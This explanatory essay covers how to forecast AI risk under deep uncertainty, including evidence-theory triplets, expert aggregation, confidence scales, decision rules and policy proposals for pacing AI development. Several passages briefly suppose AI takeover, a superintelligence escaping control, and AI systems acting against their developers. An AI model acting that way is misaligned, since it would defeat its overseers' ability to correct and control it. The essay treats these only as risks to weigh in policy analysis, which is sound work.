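*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) acknowledges signs in its own survey and earlier ones that AI experts are not accurate forecasters. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) suggests that an analyst could check each respondent's near-term answers and give more weight to the people who got them right, since many of the milestones in the 2016 survey were expected within a decade.

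### Where the record runs out

Kokotajlo's record is a reason to take seriously his predictions of what AI agents will be able to do next year. Collier considered how much Kokotajlo's first essay should raise a reader's confidence in AI 2027 and answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." The essay had to predict a few transitions correctly, from text predictors to chatbots to agents. AI 2027 covers less time but depends on more transitions, including large organisations of AI agents, models that keep learning while in use, new architectures and then the intelligence explosion. The essay's success is some evidence that AI 2027 is right about these later transitions, but that evidence weakens with each one.

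Forecasts of how society will respond have done worse than technical forecasts. The grader of the 2021 essay had the impression that its technical claims were more accurate than its claims about wider effects. The clearest failures in both of Kokotajlo's scenarios concern propaganda, public attention and the Chinese government. These were modest predictions about a few years of fairly ordinary politics, and nobody has a record of predicting how institutions behave around a superintelligence.

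There are no outcomes against which to check forecasts of a takeover or a loss of control, and a good record on unrelated rare events wouldn't clearly carry over. The next large batch of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists, to which superforecasters gave a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, that will be further evidence that the superforecasters misjudged timing, but it won't test their estimate of the danger.

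## Reporting ignorance instead of a single probability

Two advisers each tell a minister that there is a 25% chance of AI causing a catastrophe this century. One has examined nearly everything that bears on the question, and a quarter of it points to catastrophe. The other has found only four pieces of evidence, one of which points to catastrophe. The minister hears the same number from both, but a few new findings could overturn the second adviser's estimate and would barely change the first's.

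In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn, a senior fellow at CSET, proposes that forecasters report how much they don't know alongside what they do know. His method comes from evidence theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Lohn argues that uncertainty about an AI catastrophe is mostly ignorance, which probability handles less well than randomness.

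### A die with three unseen faces

Suppose someone has seen only three faces of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. Lohn distinguishes three questions about the next roll:

- How strongly does the evidence support a star? One face in six certainly has one, so the answer is 1/6. This is the Belief in a star.
- How far does the evidence leave a star open? Two faces in six certainly don't have one, which leaves 4/6. This is the Plausibility of a star.
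- How likely is a star? One in three of the visible faces has a star. If the unseen faces are similar, the probability is 1/3.

Belief is the weight of evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is one minus the weight of evidence against it. A Belief of 1/6 in a star does not imply a Belief of 5/6 in a blank, because the three unseen faces support neither. Similarly, if a witness who is 80% reliable accuses someone of murder, the jury has an 80% Belief in guilt, but the other 20% is not evidence of innocence, because an unreliable witness may still be right.

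Lohn writes the evidence as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty that the event will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. For the die, they are [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. When there is no ignorance, both equal the ordinary probability.

The minister's well-informed adviser would report [0.25, 0.75, 0], and the adviser with only scraps of evidence would report [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] (both triplets are from Lohn). The Plausibility of catastrophe is 25% for the first adviser and 99.7% for the second, who has almost no evidence either way.

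### Equal Belief behind a 250-fold gap

Lohn applies this to the sceptics and worried experts of 2023, who began with median estimates of 0.1% and 25%. The two groups could have had exactly the same Belief in catastrophe:

| | For (Belief) | Against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.5005 | 0.1% |
| Worried experts | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.9985 | 25% |

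With these numbers, the groups would agree about the case for catastrophe but disagree about how strong the case against it is and how much anyone knows. Debating whether AI systems might seek power would then waste their time, and they should instead discuss the reasons for thinking that people will stay safe.

This is only a mathematical possibility. Lohn thinks the real groups probably differed in Belief too, because the worried experts started from evidence for catastrophe and the sceptics from evidence against it. Nobody can recover the actual triplets, because the organisers asked only for probabilities. According to Lohn, the researchers behind the study have since said that methods like this one deserve more weight.

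### Turning ignorance back into a probability

Lohn converts a triplet to a probability by dividing C by C + N, which leaves out ignorance. The triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] is like having seen four faces of a thousand-sided die and found a star on one of them. Lohn's formula gives 25%, the same as if all thousand faces had been seen and 250 had stars.

That is a reasonable best guess if the four faces were a random sample. But what people know about AI is not a random sample, because it comes mostly from today's systems and from researchers who looked for particular dangers.

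An analyst could instead divide the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe, which gives an estimate of 0.001 + 0.996/2, or about 50%. For the two groups in the table, equal division raises the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 25% and the worried experts' estimate from 25% to 50%. The gap between them shrinks from 250-fold to twofold, although the evidence is the same.

In *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, Sentz and Ferson (2002) illustrate a problem with equal division, using a machine that has failed because of one of three components. An expert gives the component they know a 30% chance of being the cause and knows nothing about the other two. Splitting the remaining 70% equally gives each of those 35%, a precise figure based on no knowledge. That figure also depends on how the analyst lists the possibilities. If one of the unknown components is really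 two parts and the analyst lists them separately, each unknown part gets 23%. Likewise, an analyst who lists "catastrophe", "modest effects" and "great benefits" instead of "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe" would lower the estimate for catastrophe from 50% to 33%.

So neither a triplet nor a probability can be calculated from the other. An official who wants to know how strong the evidence is on each side has to ask the expert for that directly.

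### Combining two experts

Evidence theory also has rules for combining experts. Lohn's example has Expert A 15% certain of catastrophe and Expert B 20% certain. Suppose that both count everything else as evidence against catastrophe, so their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

| Expert A | Expert B | Product | Result |
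|---|---|---|---|
| For, 0.15 | For, 0.20 | 0.03 | Agreement on catastrophe |
| For, 0.15 | Against, 0.80 | 0.12 | Conflict |
| Against, 0.85 | For, 0.20 | 0.17 | Conflict |
| Against, 0.85 | Against, 0.80 | 0.68 | Agreement on no catastrophe |

The conflict totals 0.29. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the rest by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71. The result is [0.042, 0.958, 0], so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042. Yager's rule keeps the conflict and treats it as ignorance. The result is [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], with a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32.

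Dempster's rule makes sense if the contradiction between the experts shows only that their claims can't both be true. Yager's rule makes more sense if the experts contradict each other because they don't know enough. Under either rule, the combined Belief is lower than either expert's own figure, because the rules treat the experts as independent sources and each has provided strong evidence against catastrophe.

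The result is very different if the experts who said 15% and 20% have no evidence against catastrophe and the remainder is ignorance, giving [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Their evidence doesn't conflict, so both rules give a Belief of 0.32 and a Plausibility of 1. The same two percentages can therefore produce a combined Belief of 3% or 32%, depending on whether the remainder is evidence against catastrophe or ignorance.

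The choice of rule matters less when an analyst assigns a lot of weight to ignorance. If the analyst considers both experts only 30% reliable and treats the other 70% as ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 0.078 and a Plausibility of 0.58, while Yager's gives 0.076 and 0.59.

Neither rule suits experts who have read the same papers, because the evidence they share would count twice. Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling for these cases. With equal weights, it takes the geometric mean of each part of the triplets and rescales the results to add up to 1. For the two experts with 30% reliability, it gives [0.052, 0.248, 0.7], which is between their individual assessments. Members of most panels on AI risk share much of their evidence, so logarithmic pooling will usually be the safer choice.

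### Zadeh's doctors and Pearl's sandwich

Lohn acknowledges that the combination rules can produce paradoxes, citing Zadeh's *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). The best-known paradox, which *Zadeh Example* works through, involves two doctors and one patient. One doctor gives a 99% probability of meningitis and 1% of a brain tumour, while the other gives 99% to concussion and 1% to a tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis they share, and multiplying their probabilities for it gives 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and scales the remaining 0.0001 up to 1, so the combined probability of a tumour is 100%.

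Forecasts of superintelligence could go wrong in the same way. If one forecaster is 99% sure that it will arrive before 2035, another is 99% sure that it never will, and both give 1% to the 2080s, Dempster's rule makes the 2080s certain. Yager's rule would instead give almost complete ignorance. Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the way Zadeh set up the problem. *Zadeh Example* models it as a small network of linked claims and gets a realistic answer from the same rule. An analyst can therefore avoid the paradox, but has to notice it first, which is much harder with thirty experts than with two doctors.

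The computer scientist Judea Pearl raises a more basic objection in *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (1990). He argues that Belief measures the probability that the evidence *proves* a claim, not the probability that the claim is true. In his example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and will pay Paul $1,000 if Peter guesses which. Peter has no idea, so he tosses a coin to decide. Paul has a 50% chance of winning, but his Belief in winning is zero, because neither heads nor tails guarantees a win while the filling is unknown. If Paul learned the filling, his Belief would rise to 50% whether it was ham or turkey, because one side of the coin would then guarantee a win.

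Someone who acted on Belief would therefore pay to find out the filling, even though it makes no difference to Paul's chances. A government that acted on Belief could similarly pay for a study that would raise its concern whatever the result.

Pearl also denies that the gap between Belief and Plausibility reliably measures ignorance. In one example, one of three prisoners is guilty, and all three are equally likely to be the guilty one. A jailer tells prisoner 1 that prisoner 2 is innocent. If prisoner 1 is guilty, the jailer could have named either of the others, and nobody knows how the jailer would choose. The probability that prisoner 1 is guilty is therefore between 0 and 1/2. Dempster's rule gives a Belief and a Plausibility of exactly 1/2, so the gap disappears even though nobody has learned how the jailer chooses.

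Pearl concludes that people should convert their evidence into ordinary probabilities before making a decision, which again requires an assumption about what they don't know. But he praises evidence theory as a language for describing evidence because it resembles how people talk. Someone who says "I think so, but I'm only 20% sure" is supporting a claim, but a listener who takes the 20% as a probability would hear an argument against it. Similarly, an expert who gives a 10% chance of catastrophe may mean it as a warning.

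Lohn accepts much of this. Experts have to guess Belief and Plausibility just as they guess probabilities, so officials should be equally sceptical of both kinds of guess. Guesses of Belief and Plausibility could be worse, because analysts have had less practice with them, or better, if it is easier to judge an expert's reliability than whether the expert is right. Lohn aims to help people think and communicate clearly about risk more than to improve accuracy.

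Evidence theory lacks an agreed rule for making decisions. For the adviser with four scraps of evidence, Belief in catastrophe is 0.1% and Plausibility is 99.7%. An official might do nothing if guided by Belief, but would prepare for near-certain disaster if guided by Plausibility. Lohn suggests that high Plausibility may motivate more aggressive policy, but any claim that nobody has investigated has high Plausibility, so basing a law on it would be a mistake. The proposal is most useful for adding two questions to a request for a probability: how strong is the evidence that this will happen, and how strong is the evidence that it won't?

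### Ranges, and the climate panel's two scales

A forecaster can convey ignorance more simply by giving a range of probabilities. The well-informed adviser might say 23–27%, and the other 1–90%. Readers don't need new vocabulary to understand a range, and the forecaster doesn't have to invent precision. Lohn objects to full probability distributions because they need a shape, such as a bell curve, that the evidence rarely justifies, and a range avoids this problem.

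But a wide range doesn't show whether the forecaster has little evidence or plenty of evidence that conflicts. The forecaster also has to explain whose uncertainty the range covers. An official could quote a range of 0.13–23% from the 2023 study for the risk of catastrophe once powerful AI exists. Those figures come from the medians of two groups chosen because they disagreed, so the official shouldn't assume that the truth lies between them.

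The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) separates how likely something is from how well scientists understand it. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out a scale for each. Likelihood runs from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%). Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and is not a probability. It depends on the evidence, which can be limited, medium or robust, and on how much experts agree.

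Authors are supposed to give a probability only when their confidence in it is high or very high. They should not use "about as likely as not" (33–66%) to express a lack of knowledge. If scientists understand a process poorly, authors should describe the evidence and agreement, and explain what the outcome depends on. When one finding depends on another, they should rate the two separately.

For claims about AI, that approach might produce something like this:

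| Claim | Evidence | Agreement | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is improving its models faster than before | Medium | Medium | A range, such as 1.3 to 3 times as fast, with its assumptions |
| AI will outperform people at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100 | Limited | High | A level of confidence, or a probability if possible |
| Automated AI research will keep accelerating | Limited | Low | No number, but the conditions that would put *r* above or below 1 |
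| AI that powerful will cause a catastrophe | Limited | Low | No number, but the factors that would decide it |

The ratings are debatable, but they show why "superintelligence is coming" shouldn't get a single level of confidence. The approach gives no number for catastrophe, where officials most want one. Officials have to judge the danger anyway, so a wide range with an explanation would be more useful than no number.

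The panel has had mixed results with its scales. Critics found that authors applied them inconsistently and that the distinctions between them remained unclear, according to *Confident, likely, or both?*. "Likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%, and Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that readers interpret such words differently when the consequences are severe. Experts often defend vague wording by saying that precise probabilities could bias decision makers, a claim that researchers have rarely tested, according to *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017). An official can ask for both numerical probabilities and an assessment of the quality of the evidence.

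### The Rasmussen study's error bars

A range protects against false precision only if it is wide enough. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a reactor accident study led by Norman Rasmussen. According to its press release, a given person living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident. After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study.

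Lewis's group could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty in them. Data were often inadequate, some of the statistics were questionable, and the study could not quantify failures with a common cause. If two safety systems each fail once in a thousand times, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. But if a tenth of one system's failures come from a fire or flood that also disables the other, both fail together about once in ten thousand times. Someone who studied each system separately would miss this hundredfold increase in risk. Forecasters make the same mistake when they multiply the probabilities of the steps in an argument about AI as if the steps were independent.

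In January 1979, the NRC told Congress that it no longer regarded the study's estimate of overall risk as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). It also withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, which had not emphasised the uncertainty enough. But it still supported the study's methods, which could be used to compare designs or rank possible accidents if the data were good enough and staff took account of the criticisms.

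Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The study had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important causes of meltdowns, and according to an NRC history, the accident rescued the study's reputation. The study may even have overestimated the overall risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* judged that its average risk was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small.

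Rasmussen's team had far better evidence than anyone forecasting superintelligence, because engineers could list a reactor's parts and look up how often many of them failed. The team still made its range too narrow. The study's analysis of how accidents might happen proved more useful than its estimate of the total risk, and the same may be true of models of AI risk. The decimal place alone is reason to doubt a forecast that gives catastrophe a probability of 4.2% with no range, because it implies too much precision.

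### What to ask a forecaster

Intelligence agencies have long attached confidence levels to their judgements, usually without defining them clearly. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) divides confidence into three parts: the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how much the estimate would be likely to change with new information.

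Two decisions by US presidents show why the parts matter separately. In 2007 analysts were almost certain that Syria was building a reactor for a weapons programme, but they had found no other parts of the programme, so the CIA's director reported low confidence. The reactor was years from producing weapons-grade material, which left time to learn more, and President Bush decided not to strike. In the search for Osama bin Laden, the head of the CIA's team put the chance that he was in a compound in Pakistan at 95%, while the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. When President Obama asked why they differed, the deputy director replied that the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons had taught him to distrust circumstantial evidence. By spring 2011 analysts had run out of ways to learn more, and bin Laden might have left at any time. Obama ordered a raid, although his evidence was weaker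 than Bush's evidence about Syria.

Friedman and Zeckhauser tested these distinctions on 223 national security officials, using imaginary decisions such as whether to attempt a hostage rescue. Each part of confidence had its own effect on the officials' judgements. In another experiment, people without special training could also tell the parts apart when they made forecasts. An official therefore doesn't need evidence theory, or a course in statistics, to ask a forecaster the following:

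1. What exactly would have to happen for the forecast to come true, by what date, and what does it assume governments will do?
2. How strong is the evidence for it, and how strong is the evidence against it? "There isn't much either way" is an acceptable answer.
3. How much of the estimate comes from evidence about AI, and how much from what the forecaster believed beforehand about technology or about how fast the world changes?
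4. What range would well-informed people give, including those who disagree, and did they write down their estimates before discussing them? Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend doing so because groups tend to converge and become overconfident.
5. Which assumption changes the answer most, and could one mistake affect several steps at once?
6. What could anyone find out in the next year that would change the estimate, and by how much? For the speed of AI research inside a company, the answer may be a great deal. For the risk of extinction by 2100, the participants in the 2023 study expected to be almost as far apart in 2030, so a minister who waits for agreement on that number will probably still be waiting after the decision is due.

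## Choosing a policy when the probabilities are disputed

Governments must set policy on AI while forecasters still disagree. Decision theorists have several rules for such cases, which can lead to different choices even when everyone accepts the same facts. An invented example with two possible worlds shows how. In the slow world, AI improves steadily and institutions keep up with it. In the fast world, AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent within a few years. The government can wait, restrict development now, or prepare, which means paying for auditors, defences and legal powers that it may need later. The numbers are losses on an arbitrary scale.

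| Policy | Loss in the slow world | Loss in the fast world |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 |
| Prepare | 5 | 60 |
| Restrict | 45 | 20 |

### Three rules for one table

The usual rule is to minimise expected loss, which weights each loss by the probability of the world it occurs in. If *p* is the probability of the fast world, the expected losses are 100*p* for waiting, 5 + 55*p* for preparing and 45 − 25*p* for restricting. The break-even probabilities are about 11%, where waiting and preparing are equally good, and 50%, where preparing and restricting are equally good. A government that uses this rule waits below 11%, prepares between 11% and 50%, and restricts above 50%.

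A government could instead choose the policy with the least bad worst case. The worst losses are 100 for waiting, 60 for preparing and 45 for restricting, so the government would restrict. It would make the same choice even if the fast world had a one-in-a-million chance, because this rule ignores probability.

Minimax regret also does without probabilities, but it compares each policy with the best one available in the same world. Regret is the difference between the two losses. The smallest loss is 0 in the slow world and 20 in the fast one, which gives these regrets:

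| Policy | Regret in the slow world | Regret in the fast world | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Prepare | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| Restrict | 45 | 0 | 45 |

Preparing has the smallest maximum regret by a narrow margin, so a government using this rule would prepare. If restricting caused a loss of 35 in the slow world instead of 45, its maximum regret would be 35 and the government would restrict. If the government minimized expected loss instead, the same change would only lower the upper break-even probability from 50% to 43%.

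Adding an option that the government rejects can also change its choice under minimax regret. Suppose someone proposes seizing every data centre, with a loss of 100 in the slow world and 0 in the fast one. The government rejects this proposal because its largest regret is 100. But the proposal lowers the smallest possible loss in the fast world to 0, which raises the largest regret of preparing to 60 and leaves that of restricting at 45. The government would therefore switch from preparing to restricting.

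| Rule | What the government needs to know | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | The losses, and which side of each break-even the probability is on | Depends on *p* |
| Best worst case | Which worlds to include, and how their losses rank | Restrict |
| Minimax regret | Which worlds and policies to include, and the size of each loss | Prepare |

The expected-loss rule needs a probability, but not an exact one. An official who puts the fast world at 15% and another who puts it at 45% would both prepare. Disagreement affects the choice of policy only when a break-even probability lies between the estimates. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If that event marked the fast world, the 50% break-even would fall inside their range, and they might disagree about which policy in this table to choose.

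The losses are as hard to estimate as the probability. If preparation did little good in the fast world, with a loss there of 90 instead of 60, preparing would be the best choice only when *p* was between 33% and 36%. Each loss also has to average over good and bad outcomes within its world. The sceptics and worried experts in the 2023 study agreed that powerful AI would probably arrive this century, but differed more than a hundredfold on the chance of catastrophe if it did. Such groups could agree on *p* and still enter very different losses in the fast-world column. Setting the losses also requires weighing a delayed medicine against a greater risk of disaster, which depends on values as much as facts.

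### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for problems in which the people involved don't know, or can't agree on, how likely the outcomes are or how actions lead to them. They have used it to plan water supplies, energy and coastal defences. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, present it as an alternative to planning for a best-estimate future. Conventional analysts try to agree on the probabilities before ranking policies. Analysts using robust decision making start with a proposed policy, run it through a model under thousands of combinations of assumptions, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the policy to cope with those conditions and test it again.

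The method has roots in an argument at RAND in 1982, while a British task force was sailing to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina. Sceptics of RAND's combat simulations challenged the modellers to predict the war. The modellers declined, saying their models offered insight instead of predictions, and the sceptics wondered what use such insight was. It would have been more useful to ask whether the models could help the British decide which forces to bring.

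An early study used the method to compare four climate policies: doing nothing, a carbon tax, subsidies for clean technology, and a tax and subsidies together. The analysts built 1,611 futures by varying thirty uncertain inputs to their model. Every future reproduced the economic history of 1950–2000, but emissions in the middle of the 21st century differed by up to a factor of ten. The analysts then calculated each policy's regret in each future. The combination of tax and subsidies did well both on minimax regret and on the range of futures in which its regret stayed low, so people who disagreed about the future of solar power could still agree on the policy.

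Suppose an analyst says that a policy in the invented table fails if its expected regret exceeds 25. Waiting then fails if the fast world's probability is above 31%, preparing fails above 57%, and restricting fails below 44%. None of these policies succeeds at every probability, so the analyst would look for a new one that does.

Lempert (2025) argues in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* that analysis based on predictions can undermine trust and get in the way of good decisions. One reason is that opponents can attack the forecast instead of the policy, even when the policy would be sensible without the forecast. In debates about AI, an argument about whether to pay for independent audits easily turns into one about whether superintelligence will arrive in 2027.

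Applying the method to AI is harder, because water planners know how rivers and reservoirs work, while nobody has a comparable model of how a superintelligence would affect a country. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* proposes generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that do well in almost all of them. A simpler approach is to write a small set of contrasting scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* started from nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI could speed up AI research at least threefold, which gave 512 possible combinations. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

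One combination the team discarded as unrealistic was an AI arms race between the US and China without automated AI research. Others may find that easy to imagine. A policy is robust only across the futures that analysts choose to test, and that choice brings back judgements of probability, because leaving a future out in effect gives it a probability of zero.

### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, writing about the development of natural areas, showed that uncertainty weakens the case for any decision that can't be undone. A government that leaves a valley intact can still build a dam there later, but one that floods the valley can't reverse the decision if it learns that the valley was worth more intact. A government should therefore require more than a small expected gain before it does something irreversible, even if it doesn't mind taking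 risks.

Suppose the government in the example can prepare now and restrict later if evidence shows that it is in the fast world. The loss in the slow world is still 5. The loss in the fast world might be 35, which is more than if the government restricted immediately but much less than if it only prepared. Restricting now is then better only if the probability of the fast world is above 73%, up from 50%. This flexible policy also beats waiting at any probability above 7%, down from 11%. Its expected regret is never more than 15, so it passes the test that the three original policies failed.

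These results depend on the evidence arriving in time. If it does so in only half of cases, the average loss in the fast world is 47.5, and the break-even probability for restricting immediately falls from 73% to 59%. If it never arrives in time, the break-even probability returns to 50%.

Arrow and Fisher's argument is a reason not to adopt costly restrictions early. A country can repeal a licensing law, but it can't bring back people who died because the law delayed a drug, and officials rarely give up new powers quickly. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the government's ability to regulate competently later. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, a RAND paper by Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also tries to keep options open. It advises the US to focus on avoiding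 strategic disaster, whatever course AGI takes, instead of trying to win the race to build it or slow the race down.

The same argument counts against irreversible development. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can't recall the copies. A government can't take back a model that another country has stolen, and people could not switch off a superintelligence that had escaped their control. A government can end a pause whenever it chooses. Someone who thinks loss of control is a real possibility will see rapid development as the irreversible choice, while someone who thinks it far-fetched will see a new licensing agency that way. The value of waiting is therefore a reason to prefer whichever course leaves more options, but people still have to judge which one that is.

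The historian of science David Collingridge described another problem with waiting. A technology is easiest to change when it is new, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, industries and habits have formed around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that controlling a risk takes technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support as well as knowledge. Even with early evidence that it is in the fast world, a government with none of the other four will act too late.

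### Arguments against acting on contested numbers

Some critics think a government should not let disputed forecasts guide it, even with a careful decision rule. One of their arguments is about legitimacy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the principle that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This principle matters most when a policy burdens some people more than others. If a government banned developers from publishing model weights, the people and companies that benefit from open models would bear most of the burden, and the government would owe them a better reason than a speculative future risk.

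The principle is sound, but it doesn't automatically favour leaving AI companies alone. People exposed to a danger are also owed a justification. With the losses in the invented table, a government that waits is acting as if the fast world were less than 11% likely, and it owes the public an explanation of that estimate too.

How a government adopts a policy also affects its legitimacy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan give three marks of an extraordinary measure: it responds to undemonstrated harm, it burdens people who are not directly responsible, and it bypasses normal government procedures. The more of these marks a measure has, the stronger its justification must be. A pause that the president imposed by emergency order would have all three, while one that Congress passed after public hearings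 would avoid the third, even if people disputed the forecasts behind it. Even OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that decisions about the pace of AI should go through democratic processes and not belong to any one company.

Another objection is that when policy is chosen by expected loss, a very unlikely disaster can decide it if the disaster is bad enough. The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal reasoned similarly that people should believe in God however unlikely God's existence is, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. If every loss in the fast world were a thousand times larger, the government in the example would restrict AI once the fast world's probability passed 0.1%. If they were a million times larger, a one-in-a-million chance would be enough. Anyone could then justify any policy by describing a terrible enough disaster. Opponents of restrictions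 could argue that they might prevent the one invention that would have stopped a future plague. The decision would then depend on comparing two tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate.

Rules that ignore probability don't solve this problem and can make it worse. If a government added a world where hostile aliens arrive to the table, choosing by the worst case would lead it to spend everything on planetary defence. The government therefore has to decide which worlds are likely enough to include, which again requires a rough estimate of probability.

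Defenders of the forecasts reply that current estimates are not tiny. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of AI killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2–10%, and even the sceptics in the 2023 study put the risk of an existential catastrophe at about one in a thousand. Governments routinely act on smaller risks. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

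This reply answers the comparison with Pascal's wager, which works for any probability above zero. It is less convincing as evidence that the danger is real, because aviation engineers have data on failing parts, while the AI estimates are mostly judgement. Forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive are better supported, but a 50% chance that it arrives soon does not imply a 50% chance of disaster.

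The critics' most practical argument is that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI proves to be ordinary, as Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect the main harms of ordinary AI to resemble those of earlier technologies, such as inequality. A policy that concentrates AI in a few approved companies could easily increase these harms.

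Their later essay describes how restrictions might grow. Preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has taken treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation, and it was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, because the techniques are well known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading would therefore have to license model releases, then restrict open models, and perhaps control what researchers publish or where they travel. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

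These examples are strong evidence against controlling who may use a technology that is easy to copy. They are weaker evidence against limiting research inside a few companies with enormous data centres, which are much harder to hide or copy than software. Such a limit would not stop the public from using existing models.

Critics also have to answer the objection that evidence may come too late, which Narayanan and Kapoor concede is possible with existential risks. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against setting aside risks because they are "speculative" and against waiting to prepare until risks are immediate. A late start could also lead to worse restrictions. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, worries that if serious harm comes before the government has a plan, frightened politicians will turn to crude measures such as a ban on new data centres.

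### Resilience or pacing

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm from any source and recover from it. For cyberattacks, they would fund AI-assisted testing of schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and reward people who report flaws. For biological attacks, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and hire trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

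Kapoor and Narayanan draw their main evidence from computer security. Automated tools that anyone could download have found software flaws on a superhuman scale for years. Defenders gained more from the tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. A society can learn from such attacks but might not recover from a loss of control, so the analogy fits misuse much better than it fits AI systems that act against their developers.

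They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in itself. Kapoor and colleagues plan to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement to give early warning of its effects. They have moved somewhat towards the other side, since they now write that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. But they still think many of AI's critics rely too much on slowing it down and neglect the institutions that will have to cope with it.

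The AI Futures Project wants to limit the speed of development directly, which it calls pacing. In August 2026 it proposed four ways for the US government to do this.

| Proposal | How it would work | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | They could stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares of computing | For example, at least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when the danger is lower |
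| Older models only | AI research may use only models that finished training at least, say, nine months earlier | Auditors must decide which uses count as AI research |
| Limit on risk | Outside assessors estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe | Companies could press the assessors, and a government could punish its enemies |

The group prefers the limit on risk in principle, because it would reward a company for using safer methods as well as for slowing down. The group supposes, for illustration, that development at full speed would carry a 75% risk of an AI takeover, and that the US could cut this to 40% without falling behind China. With three leading companies, it calculates an average of roughly 1% a month. If each company were allowed that much, three companies that used their full allowance would reach a total of about 42% in 18 months and about 60% in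 30 months. A monthly limit therefore doesn't cap the total risk if pacing makes the dangerous period longer. It also requires assessors to tell a 1% risk from a 2% one, a kind of precision that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has.

The rule about older models depends less on forecasts, because it would greatly slow an explosion driven by AI but have little effect if AI contributes little to AI research. The AI Futures Project hopes that sceptics will accept it for this reason. But the rule would no longer be a small burden if the group's recent estimates are right. They imply that AI was speeding up progress 1.2-fold in May 2026 and 1.7-fold in November. A company that could use only models from February or earlier might lose most of that gain, which would slow its progress by about 30%.

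Chinese competition limits how long the US could delay superintelligence on its own. The AI Futures Project thinks Chinese developers are four to eight months behind, but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because they learn so much from American models. A longer delay would need an agreement. The group's *AI 2040* describes one in which the US and China postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group does not oppose growth and that avoiding the risks is the way to benefit from it.

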